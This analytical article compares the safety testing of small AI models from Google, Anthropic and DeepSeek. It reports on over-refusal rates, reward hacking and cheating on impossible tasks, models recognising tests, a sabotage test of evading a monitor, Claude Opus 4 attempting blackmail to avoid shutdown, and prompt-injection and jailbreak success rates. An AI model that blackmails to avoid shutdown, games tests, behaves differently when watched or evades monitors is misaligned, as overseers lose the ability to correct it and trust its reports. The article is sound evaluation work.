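| Domain | Result for 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
| Cybersecurity | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
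| Harmful manipulation | Below the alert threshold |
| Machine learning research | Below the alert threshold for speeding up research; critical level for automating it not reached |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked level not reached |

Tracked levels were new in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, they trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk becomes significant but is still below a critical level.

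The CBRN result is the most important, because Gemini 3 Pro had not reached that alert threshold nine months earlier. Some of the experts who tested 3.7 Flash obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios. Google still placed the model below the critical level, because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. Google had revised its framework since testing Gemini 3 Pro, so the two results may not be strictly comparable. Even so, Google would have missed the CBRN result if it had relied on its tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

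In the tests, 3.7 Flash was also better than 3.1 Pro at understanding its situation. It could recognise a test environment but could not get around the restrictions there. A model that recognises tests may behave differently in them, which makes other results harder to trust.

Three weeks later, Google released 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies on the results for 3.7 Flash, the previous model in the same tier. Google wrote that its assessments found no material increase in the relevant domains, but it published no scores. It had run extra cybersecurity tests on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash because earlier models had reached the alert threshold. 3.7 Flash had reached that threshold and the one for CBRN, but the 3.8 Flash card reports no extra tests in either domain.

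Google had a reasonable case for reusing the results, since it had built 3.8 Flash directly on a model it had just tested. But this was its third Flash release in six weeks, and a company releasing models that quickly has a strong reason to avoid repeating slow tests with human experts. Competition may have contributed to that pace, but none of this shows that low prices did.

### Where the inference can fail

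Google's original argument is logically valid. If the larger model is below the critical level in some domain, and the smaller model is no more capable in that domain, then the smaller model is also below that level. But it is difficult to establish that both premises are true.

A smaller model that is less capable overall can still outperform a larger one from the same generation in an important domain, such as coding. Google reported at launch that Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, compared with 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The higher score doesn't make Flash better at designing a weapon.

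Relying on a larger model's tests is a bigger problem when that model is older. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) contains most of Google's figures comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, with the small models that relied on its safety results.

| Test | 3.1 Pro | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 54.2% | 55.1% | 58.7% | 54.2% |
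| DeepSWE (long software projects) | 12% | 37% | 49% | Not listed |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning engineering) | 42.6% | 49.7% | 63.9% | 39.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 76.2% | 78.4% | 83.0% | 74.0% |
| Knowledge work (Elo rating) | 965 | 1349 | 1421 | 1140 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 44.4% | 40.2% | Not listed | Not listed |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 77.1% | 72.1% | Not listed | Not listed |

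By July, Flash was well ahead of Pro on software and office work. Even Flash-Lite matched Pro on SWE-Bench Pro, and its output cost about a fifth as much. Pro was still ahead of 3.5 Flash on academic questions and abstract puzzles, so relying on tests of Pro looks safer for risks that depend mainly on scientific knowledge.

Relying on tests of a larger model looks weakest for machine learning research, one of Google's severe-risk domains. 3.6 Flash scored 21 percentage points higher than 3.1 Pro on MLE-Bench, which is difficult to reconcile with Google's conclusion that there was no material increase in any relevant domain. Google doesn't use MLE-Bench to test for its critical levels, and the benchmark involves building models for set tasks, which is easier than running a research project. But a gain of that size was a good reason to test 3.6 Flash directly, and Google reported a direct test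 only for cybersecurity.

The later assessment of 3.7 Flash suggests that Google's conclusion was still correct. The newer model could do individual coding tasks but could not combine them into a complete research project without human help. Since 3.7 Flash was generally stronger than 3.6 Flash, the earlier model was very probably below the critical level too. Google did not have this evidence until about three weeks after 3.6 Flash went on sale.

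Further training can also raise a model's ability in one domain. Android Authority reported that Google released 3.8 Flash alongside a restricted-access variant for finding and repairing security flaws. One could infer little about a version with that kind of specialised training from an ordinary Flash model's general benchmark results.

The inference also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out everything a model can do. If they stop too early with the larger model, they may place it below a critical level that it could reach, and that mistake carries over to the assessment of the smaller model. OpenAI saw a similar risk when GPT-5 mini beat its flagship at simulated network attacks, probably by working longer on each attempt. For 3.1 Flash-Lite, Google somewhat reduced the chance of this error by relying on results for Pro with Deep Think, a mode that makes Pro reason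 for longer.

A low price can make a less capable model more useful to an attacker. Google DeepMind wrote in its report on Gemini 3 Pro that its cybersecurity assessment considers how much a model could reduce the cost of a major attack. Output cost $12 per million tokens from Gemini 3.1 Pro and $2.50 from 3.5 Flash-Lite, so an attacker could buy 4.8 times as much output from Flash-Lite for the same money.

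Suppose Pro completes one step of an attack in 10% of attempts and Flash-Lite does so in 5% (invented figures). If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate. Ten attempts with Pro give a 65% chance. If both models use the same number of tokens per attempt, the budget for those ten attempts pays for 48 with Flash-Lite, which give a 91% chance. The extra attempts help little if Flash-Lite cannot do the step at all, or if a failed attempt alerts the victim.

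### How Google distils its Flash models

Distillation gives some reason to expect a small model to be weaker than a larger one. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google uses distillation for models of Flash size and smaller, as it did for the 1.5 generation.

In this form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token at each point in a text. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 6% (invented figures), so the student learns which wrong answers are plausible as well as which answer is right.

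Storing a probability for every possible token would take a lot of space, so Google stores only k of them at each point. This still multiplies the storage needed by k, but Google considered it worthwhile because distillation significantly improved the smaller models while keeping them cheap to run. Google presented the method as a way to improve quality and gave no measure of how much of a teacher's safe behaviour the student keeps.

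A distilled model that only imitates its teacher will usually remain weaker, but Google also trains its small models further. Google based 3 Flash on 3 Pro, 3.5 Flash on 3 Flash, and each later Flash on the one before it, so the later models are several steps away from any Pro model. It did not list 3.1 Pro as a starting point for 3.5 Flash or 3.6 Flash, although it relied on 3.1 Pro's safety results for both. Distillation therefore provides little support for applying those results to either model.

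### Behaviour tests on the small models

Google's inference from tests of a larger model does not cover how a smaller model behaves, because a less capable model can still refuse less often or be easier to manipulate, as o4-mini was in OpenAI's maths tutor test.

Google's results for 2.5 Flash-Lite show that better reasoning does not reliably improve behaviour even within one model. Developers can turn its reasoning on or off. Its rate of policy violations in text was 1.2 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's with reasoning off and 3.7 points higher with it on. For requests that included images, the rate was 0.4 points lower with reasoning off and 5.6 points lower with it on.

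Google does test the behaviour of each small model directly. Its automated tests measure violations of its content policies in text, in several languages and in answers about images. They also measure the tone of refusals and how often a model refuses borderline but acceptable requests. The table gives the change from the preceding model in the same tier, in percentage points. Lower is better for every measure except tone, where higher is better.

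| Small model | Text violations | Multilingual violations | Image violations | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning on | +3.7 | +1.1 | −5.6 | +9.9 | Not listed |
| 3 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −1.84 | −21.7 | +14.59 | −14.41 |
| 3.5 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | −8.14 | −0.92 | 0 | +3.04 | +5.32 |
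| 3.6 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

Most violation rates fell or stayed the same. The biggest improvement in text came from 3.5 Flash-Lite, in the cheapest tier, but that model also refused more acceptable requests. Google explained that the model was more likely to refuse on sensitive topics to remain safe. The clearest increase in violations was 5.4 points, in the multilingual test of 3.8 Flash.

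Google called that a slight regression, but readers can't judge because it published only the change, not the rates before and after. An increase from 1% to 6.4% would mean more than six times as many violations, while an increase from 30% to 35.4% would mean less than a fifth more. Google's staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious, which makes the increase less worrying. Google also revises its tests between cards, so readers can't add up the changes to follow a tier over time. They also can't use these figures to tell whether Flash-Lite is more or less safe than Pro.

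Red teams of specialists from outside the model's development team also attack each model by hand. They found that the models in the table from 3 Flash onwards met the child-safety thresholds Google requires for launch. They saw similar or better performance on Google's content policies overall than in earlier models. From 3.5 Flash onwards, they also compared each model with 3.1 Pro on problems outside those policies and found no egregious concerns. Google did not publish the thresholds or the red teams' scores.

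The card for 2.5 Flash-Lite describes Google's safety review in more detail than the later cards do. Google used automated red teaming, separate evaluators whose prompts the developers could not see, and an internal council that made release decisions. Google refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for the methods behind 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the shorter cards don't show that Google stopped doing this work.

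Google recommends Flash for agents, which use tools and take actions for a user, but the Flash model cards give no scores for resisting prompt injections or avoiding destructive actions. OpenAI published both kinds of score for GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026. Google may have run such tests internally, but developers can't compare the two companies' small models on these points.

### Saving evaluators' time

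The best defence of Google's approach is that it avoids duplicate tests when skilled evaluators are scarce. Google published model cards for seven Flash and Flash-Lite models between December 2025 and September 2026. Full assessments of all seven would have taken time that experts could have spent on harder tests of the strongest model. If the strongest model is well below a critical level, repeating every test on a clearly weaker model will rarely change the decision to release the weaker one.

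According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google also runs automated benchmarks on new versions, rather than relying on size alone, to see whether they need another severe-risk assessment. If Google published those results for each small model, outsiders could check, without another round of expert testing, whether it was right to rely on the larger model's tests.

Outsiders have had limited evidence about the larger models too. In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page listed only one full severe-risk report, for Gemini 3 Pro. For 3.1 Pro, whose test results Google relied on for four small models, Google directed readers to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

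Prices do not explain when Google tested Flash directly. It was already relying on a larger model's results in July 2025, a year before the price war. It did the same for 3.5 Flash-Lite in July 2026, even though it had raised the output price from $1.50 for the previous version to $2.50. In mid-August, when Flash was selling at half price, Google reported its only full assessment of a Flash model. This is one case, and the price was promotional, but it does not fit the idea that price cuts lead to less testing.

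Google's latest small model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, has less public documentation. Google released it on 12 November as the everyday model below Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon (Rojas, 2026, *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks*). It replaces 3.8 Flash (LeMagIT, 2026, *IA : Gemini 4 Hydrogen pèche (lui aussi) par gourmandise*). Eleven days after the launch, Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, listed a card for Argon but none for Hydrogen or Carbon. Google had published Gemini 3 Flash's card on the day that model launched.

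Tests of Argon would be a better basis for judging Hydrogen than tests of 3.1 Pro were for judging 3.6 Flash, because Argon belongs to the same generation as Hydrogen and Google had updated Argon's card only a month earlier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers every severe-risk domain. It also examines whether Argon cheats or exceeds its instructions, but those results would not show how Hydrogen behaves. A published assessment of Hydrogen's behaviour would be especially useful because free users and Google Search rely on it. Hydrogen costs twice as much as 3.7 Flash did at its promotional price, so a price cut can't explain Hydrogen's missing card.

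## Claude Haiku 4.5: a small model with a full safety assessment

In October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a model in its cheapest tier, with a separate 39-page system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers refusals, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment, cheating on coding tasks, the model's possible welfare and its ability to help make weapons. Two months earlier, OpenAI had put most of its results for GPT-5 mini and nano in an appendix.

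Haiku 4.5 still received less testing than Sonnet 4.5, the model one tier up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5, published the previous month, is almost four times as long as the one for Haiku 4.5.

| Published work | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, long conversations, child safety, bias | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious use of agents, prompt injection | Yes | Yes |
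| Automated alignment audit | Yes | Yes |
| Cheating on coding tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Separate honesty tests | Yes | No |
| Hacking ability | Several test suites, including simulated networks | Part of one benchmark |
| Ability to automate AI research | Software tasks and two sets of research tasks | Software tasks |
| Study of the model's internal workings | Yes | No |
| Outside alignment testing | UK AISI and Apollo Research | None |
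| Model welfare | Broader study | A few measures |

Anthropic described Haiku's alignment assessment as "somewhat lighter-weight" and said this was because the model did not advance the frontier of capability. It gave much the same reason for leaving out government testing, the study of the model's internal workings and the full welfare assessment. OpenAI and Google also reserved their most labour-intensive work for stronger models, but Anthropic was unusually open about what it had left out and why.

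### Refusals, agents and cheating

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to harmful requests | 99.38% | 99.29% | 99.72% |
| Refusals of harmless requests (lower is better) | 0.02% | 0.02% | 4.26% |
| Refusals of malicious requests in Claude Code | 69.39% | 66.94% | 70.00% |
| The same, with extra instructions | 99.17% | 95.51% | 79.92% |
| Prompt injections resisted when operating a computer | 72.2% | 78.0% | Not applicable |
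| The same, with a classifier | 92.4% | 82.6% | Not applicable |
| Writing code that only passes the tests (lower is better) | 6% | 1% | 60% |
| Cheating on impossible tasks (lower is better) | 30% | 53% | 33% |

Haiku 4.5 refused harmful requests about as reliably as Sonnet 4.5. In long conversations on dangerous subjects, it failed at most 5% of the time in any category, while Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25% of the time in some.

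Two inexpensive additions made the model much safer as an agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, extra instructions raised its refusals of malicious requests from 69% to 99%. It still helped with 88% of sensitive but permitted requests, compared with 89% without the instructions. Sonnet, given the same instructions, helped with all such requests. When the model operated a computer, a runtime classifier reduced the success rate of prompt injections from about 28% to 8%.

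The last two rows measure reward hacking, which means meeting a task's stated requirements while ignoring its purpose. A model asked to write a sorting program might write one that returns the right answer only for the lists in the test. Haiku 4.5 did this more often than Sonnet 4.5 but cheated less on impossible tasks. On average, the two were about equal.

Haiku did worse than Sonnet on some tests that depend on comprehension. On a test of social bias, it answered 71.2% of questions correctly when the text contained the answer, compared with 82.2% for Sonnet and 76.7% for the older Haiku 3.5. Its answers on opposing political views were substantially lopsided 10% of the time, compared with 3.3% for Sonnet.

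Anthropic limited its welfare assessment to measuring eight traits, such as whether the model expressed positive or negative feelings, and testing whether it would rather do a task or opt out. Haiku 4.5 was less emotive and less positive than earlier models but more inclined to engage with tasks. Anthropic was unsure how to interpret these results.

### How the automated alignment audit works

In the audit, a copy of Sonnet 4.5 investigates the target model. The auditor writes the target's system prompt, plays the user, and invents both the tools and the results they return. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. It might give the target access to a company's files and see whether the target helps with fraud, deceives the user or takes drastic action that nobody requested.

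Sonnet 4.5 then grades the transcripts. For Haiku 4.5, it scored 830 transcripts on 18 measures, including deception, flattery, self-preservation and cooperation with terrorism. Each score is an average over all scenarios, including many where the behaviour was unlikely to arise. The absolute scores therefore mean little, but they are useful for comparing models.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that Haiku 4.5 had a statistically significantly lower overall rate of misaligned behaviour than both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, the largest of the three, and called Haiku its safest model yet by this metric. In the system card, Anthropic wrote more cautiously that Haiku scored slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 but that it could not be confident in such a fine comparison. Both statements can be true, because a significance test accounts for chance differences between samples but not for flaws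 in the audit.

Sonnet 4.5 graded its own behaviour as well as Haiku's, which may have skewed the results. Anthropic had found a slight bias towards the Claude name in Haiku 4.5. When Haiku had to choose the best of three anonymous models from a table of results, it picked the one with the best numbers. When one of the others was labelled Claude, Haiku sometimes picked that one and gave a different reason. A bias towards its own answers would have favoured Sonnet over Haiku, so it can't explain Haiku's lead. It might have disadvantaged Opus 4.1, an older model with a different style.

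### Test awareness and low capability

A more serious problem is that in 9% of the audit transcripts, Haiku 4.5 wrote that it might be under evaluation, over three times the rate for Opus 4.1. These transcripts tended to come from scenarios with more aggressive methods, where bad behaviour would be most informative.

Even if Haiku suspects a test in only 9% of conversations, an audit could substantially understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves in 2% of the conversations where it suspects nothing. Where it suspects a test, it behaves perfectly, but it would misbehave in 20% of those conversations if they were real (the 2% and 20% are invented). The audit would record a rate of about 1.8%, but the true rate would be about 3.6%. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

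Anthropic acknowledged that test awareness reduced its trust in the results, but thought it very unlikely that this awareness was hiding urgent problems. It based this judgement partly on its study of the larger Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers had suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and examined how its behaviour changed. Anthropic considered the two models similar, but using a larger model's behaviour to predict a smaller one's is a weaker inference than concluding that the smaller model lacks a dangerous ability because the larger one does.

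Low capability is a less convincing explanation for Haiku's good results. Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives the model 143 on an index that combines many benchmarks, level with the two models Anthropic had released in May 2025, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Yet Opus 4 wrote code that did no more than pass the tests in 16% of cases, compared with 6% for Haiku 4.5, and cheated on 85% of impossible tasks, compared with 30%. The much less capable Haiku 3.5 did far worse than Haiku 4.5 on the alignment audit.

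Capability does matter for some kinds of misbehaviour. In a sabotage test, Anthropic told models to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. When Haiku 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, it usually gave itself away. When it didn't, it occasionally succeeded, but less often than other recent Claude models. This makes Haiku less dangerous if it does misbehave.

### Why Haiku 4.5 was under Level 2

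At the time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Each level had its own standard of safeguards and security measures, with stricter standards for more dangerous models. The main concern at Level 3 was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological weapons. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under Level 2, although Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were under Level 3.

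Level 3 adds classifiers that check conversations in real time and block help with such weapons, along with stronger protection against theft of the model. A Level 2 model still has refusal training, and Anthropic can act against accounts that break its rules. But if the model's refusals fail, Level 2 does not require a dedicated weapons filter to stop the answer. The difference can also affect running costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, found that an early version of these classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model.

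To justify the lower level, Anthropic compared Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4, which was already on sale under Level 2.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| DNA and protein sequences | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloning experiments | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Reading scientific figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| First long virology task | 0.76 | 0.60 |
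| Second long virology task | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hard software tasks | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Hacking challenges | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

Haiku scored lower on most of the biology tests and was well below the 50% threshold on software. Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking. Most of Haiku's biology scores were close to Sonnet 4's, but it did much better than Sonnet 4 on the first long virology task, though still below Opus 4.1's score of 0.85. Anthropic attributed the higher score mainly to the part about designing genetic sequences and noted that Haiku did very badly on the same part of the second task. Haiku did slightly better than earlier models on one measure of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, but it did not pass reliably.

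Anthropic tested several versions of Haiku, including some without safety training, and reported results for the version that scored highest on most tests. This makes it less likely that refusals hid dangerous knowledge. All the tests were automated, with no expert red-teaming and no trials of whether the model helped real people.

Anthropic also relied on automated tests to set Sonnet 4.5's level, so in that respect it did not hold the cheaper model to a lower standard of evidence. But it applied the Level 3 protections to Sonnet 4.5 as a precaution, because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them. For Haiku, it used automated tests to justify leaving those protections off. If the tests underestimated how dangerous both models were, only Sonnet would have had the Level 3 filters.

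### Training on reasons

Anthropic later reported a finding about how to train good behaviour, using an evaluation called agentic misalignment. In the evaluation's blackmail scenario, a model manages a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. In Anthropic's original experiments in 2025, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score* quotes Anthropic as saying that training on prompts closely resembling the blackmail scenario reduced blackmail significantly but "did not improve performance" on a separate alignment audit. Training on the principles behind good behaviour worked better. A model that has practised refusing to blackmail executives may have learned only to recognise that story, and understanding why coercion is wrong gives it a reason to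 avoid coercion in other situations.

Quantum Zeitgeist also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the evaluation and never engages in blackmail. This is weak evidence about Haiku 4.5 itself, which recognised the blackmail scenario and two similar ones as tests so often that Anthropic declined to publish full results in October 2025. Anthropic reported almost perfect behaviour, with a handful of exceptions that may have been misunderstandings, but said it did not trust the results to represent real situations. The separate audit is better evidence, though test awareness affected that too.

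### Later Sonnet and Haiku models

Haiku 4.5's lead over larger models did not become a general pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (30 June 2026) for Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. Sonnet 5 behaved better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but Anthropic found that it did worse than more capable recent models from the Opus tier and the still more powerful Mythos class. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 also misbehaved less than Sonnet 5 in the automated audit.

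*Section 4a*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic had already described that much larger model in April as its best-aligned so far "by a significant margin". Anthropic still thought Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any of its models, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. A cheap model can therefore behave worse than a flagship and still pose less risk of catastrophe.

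Sonnet 5.5 followed in September at the same price as Sonnet 5, $2 and $10. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it matched or improved on Sonnet 5 on most measures in the automated audit. According to a summary of the Sonnet 5.5 card (Anthropic, 2026), in about 4,100 simulated sessions the model did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour, but Opus 5.5 did better still on most of them. On a test of honesty under pressure, Sonnet 5.5 stuck to what it believed more often than Opus 5.5 but less often than Sonnet 5.

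Haiku 5.5 is the more important price comparison because Anthropic launched it in October 2026 at a tenth of Haiku 4.5's price for ordinary prompts. Anthropic tested the models below without the extra safeguards in its products.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of malicious coding requests | 66.6% | 84.3% | 85.2% | 81.0% |
| Refusals of harmful computer tasks | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
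| Successful prompt injection within 15 attempts (lower is better) | 83.2% | 7.1% | Not listed | 1.0% |

Haiku 5.5 was close to the two larger models at refusing harmful work, and slightly ahead of both on computer tasks. It was still easier to hijack than Opus 5.5, mainly when operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded in 24.4% of cases. In a separate test, an automated attacker trained against earlier Claude models succeeded in 58% of its attempts against Haiku 4.5 on coding tasks, but in fewer than one in a thousand against Haiku 5.5.

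*Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Haiku 5.5 performed worse in long conversations about weapons when developers used it without a system prompt. Anthropic also found remaining weaknesses in conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and advised developers to add their own safeguards.

Haiku 5.5 has stronger runtime protection than Haiku 4.5. Anthropic assumes that Haiku 5.5 could seriously help a person with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it blocks such help with the same automated filters it used for Opus 5, a much more expensive model. Anthropic again relied only on automated weapons tests because Haiku was "not at the frontier", but this time it added protection based on the results. Haiku 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards are also stricter than Haiku 4.5's, though lighter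 than Sonnet 5.5's. That difference fits the models' abilities, since a pre-release Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of a set of multi-stage hacking challenges and Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%.

### Shared work or a higher price

Haiku 4.5 was expensive for a small model. It cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a third of Sonnet 4.5's price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts entry-level Claude Haiku 4.5 hybrid reasoning model* (2025). GPT-5 mini cost $0.25 and $2, and GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each charged less than a tenth of Haiku's price for output. Anthropic may have published more safety work because it earned more from each token.

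But much of that work was probably cheap to repeat. Anthropic had already built the tests for Sonnet 4.5 and ran the same agent-safety tests on Haiku. If the auditor used 200,000 tokens for each of the 830 transcripts (an invented figure), the total would have been about $2,500, even at Sonnet 4.5's full output price of $15 per million. Designing the audit and interpreting its results cost much more, but Anthropic could reuse most of the design work across models. Training on principles could also be cheap to repeat if the same material works for every tier.

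Haiku 5.5 supports the view that shared work matters more than a tier's price. Anthropic cut the price by 90% and still repeated a broad set of tests, improved most results and added weapons filters. Lower serving costs or revenue from Opus and Sonnet may have helped pay for this, so the case does not show that a company selling only small models could do the same. The more labour-intensive work, such as trials with human participants, was missing at both prices.

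A higher price also did not keep Haiku 4.5 safe as attacks improved. In October 2025, it had some of the best scores among 25 model variants on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. A year later, on a benchmark that Gray Swan created with British and American government institutes, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against it 83.2% of the time. Haiku 4.5 was still Anthropic's newest small model throughout that year, and its price had not changed.

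## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models: reasoning gained and safety lost

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large reasoning model, and six much smaller models trained to reason in the same way. Anyone can download all seven. DeepSeek also described its training methods in unusual detail, so outsiders can compare how it trained the small models with how they behave.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models to widen access to powerful AI while using less energy, according to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The small models reasoned well. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the two largest beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematics.

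### What the small models learned from

R1 has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek distilled it into six smaller models, four based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two based on Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek fine-tuned all six on the same 804,745 examples, which the supplement to its *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) lists by subject.

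| Subject | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% |
| General (writing, questions, role-play) | 177,812 | 22% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1% |
| Science | 10,124 | 1% |

The distilled models' training data has no safety category. DeepSeek took some of the general examples from the training data of an earlier model, V3, so a few may have contained refusals.

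The distilled models learned to reason from examples written by an early version of R1, before R1 received its safety training. In that later training, DeepSeek used a separate model to reward R1 for safe answers. The reward model had been trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

Five of the six students also started from models without instruction tuning, the stage in which companies usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests. For those five, "safety lost" means they lack the safety training in Alibaba's or Meta's own finished versions. Only the largest, which DeepSeek built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, started with much safety training.

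DeepSeek's safety report covers R1 itself, which averaged 85.9% on six public safety tests without a filter and 95.0% with the filter DeepSeek runs in its own service. That filter checks the user's message for risky keywords and sends suspicious conversations to V3 for review. People who download a model do not get the filter, although DeepSeek recommended that developers build a similar one.

### The aiXamine tests

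*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models, including some of those distilled from R1. It also tested Cogito, a family of models that the company Deep Cogito built from some of the same Qwen and Llama models using a different distillation method.

The headline result concerns adversarial robustness, which here means how well a model does a simple language task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, after someone has altered the wording to confuse it. A related test uses reviews rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespeare's. Separate tests cover harmful requests and jailbreaks. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

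| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | R1 student, Llama 8B | R1 student, Qwen 14B | Later R1 student, Qwen3 8B | Four Cogito models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 56.9 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 65.6 | 28.9 to 64.7 |
| Text in unfamiliar styles | 79.4 | 10.0 | 30.5 | 86.4 | 79.9 to 89.4 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 96.6 | 73.4 | 83.0 | 88.8 | 89.3 to 98.6 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 55.4 | 43.9 | 46.3 | 59.4 | 49.1 to 55.7 |
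| Answering harmless requests | 90.3 | 89.2 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 74.8 to 91.5 |

R1 distillation cut adversarial robustness to near zero on Llama 8B and reduced it sharply on Qwen 14B. Cogito's method increased robustness on the same Qwen model and lowered it moderately on Llama.

The distilled models also did worse on harmful requests. A later version of R1 scored 97.4 on that test, so the two early distilled models were far less safe than their teacher. The differences were smaller on jailbreaks, partly because R1 scored only 51.8 on them.

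### Why robustness might have collapsed

Deniz and colleagues blame off-policy distillation, in which a student model trains only on text its teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student also writes its own answers and is corrected using the teacher's probabilities for each token. This correction requires both models to use the same token vocabulary. DeepSeek's vocabulary did not match its students', so the students trained only on finished text.

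The training penalty for a teacher's answer y to a question x is −log p(y|x), where p is the probability the student assigns to that answer. If the student assigns the teacher's next token a probability of 60%, the penalty is 0.51, and at 99% it falls to 0.01. Training therefore pushes the student to put almost all its probability on the teacher's exact words. On this account, the student becomes overconfident, and a slight change in the input can change its answer.

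The researchers also gave each model 50 altered film reviews, recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, and compared them with the original model's activations. The measure they used is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The R1 students averaged 0.09 on Llama and 0.07 on Qwen, while the Cogito models averaged 0.83 and 0.53.

These figures show that R1 distillation changed the models much more than Cogito's method did, but not that it made them overconfident. At the end of a prompt, an R1 student is about to reason, while the original model is about to answer, so their activations would probably differ even without overconfidence. The theory also doesn't easily explain the later student, which DeepSeek built on Qwen3 8B and released in May 2025. Its robustness did not collapse, although DeepSeek presumably trained it on finished text too.

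The lowest scores may partly reflect how the test worked. Random guessing would get about half the film reviews right, but the Llama student scored 10.0 on reviews that had merely been rewritten in another style, so it probably often failed to give an answer the scoring program could recognise. The researchers cut off answers at 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek's training examples averaged more than 5,000, so the student may still have been reasoning when it reached the limit. The cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because R1 also reasons at length and scored 86.2 on the same test.

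The lower scores on harmful requests are more relevant to safety than the collapse in robustness. But that comparison probably shows the difference between Meta's instruction-tuned Llama and a model DeepSeek built from the base version, so it doesn't measure how much safety training the distillation erased.

### The Huawei study

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei study, tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The researchers used about 22,000 harmful prompts, many disguised with one of 56 jailbreak techniques, and made 4.6 million requests in all.

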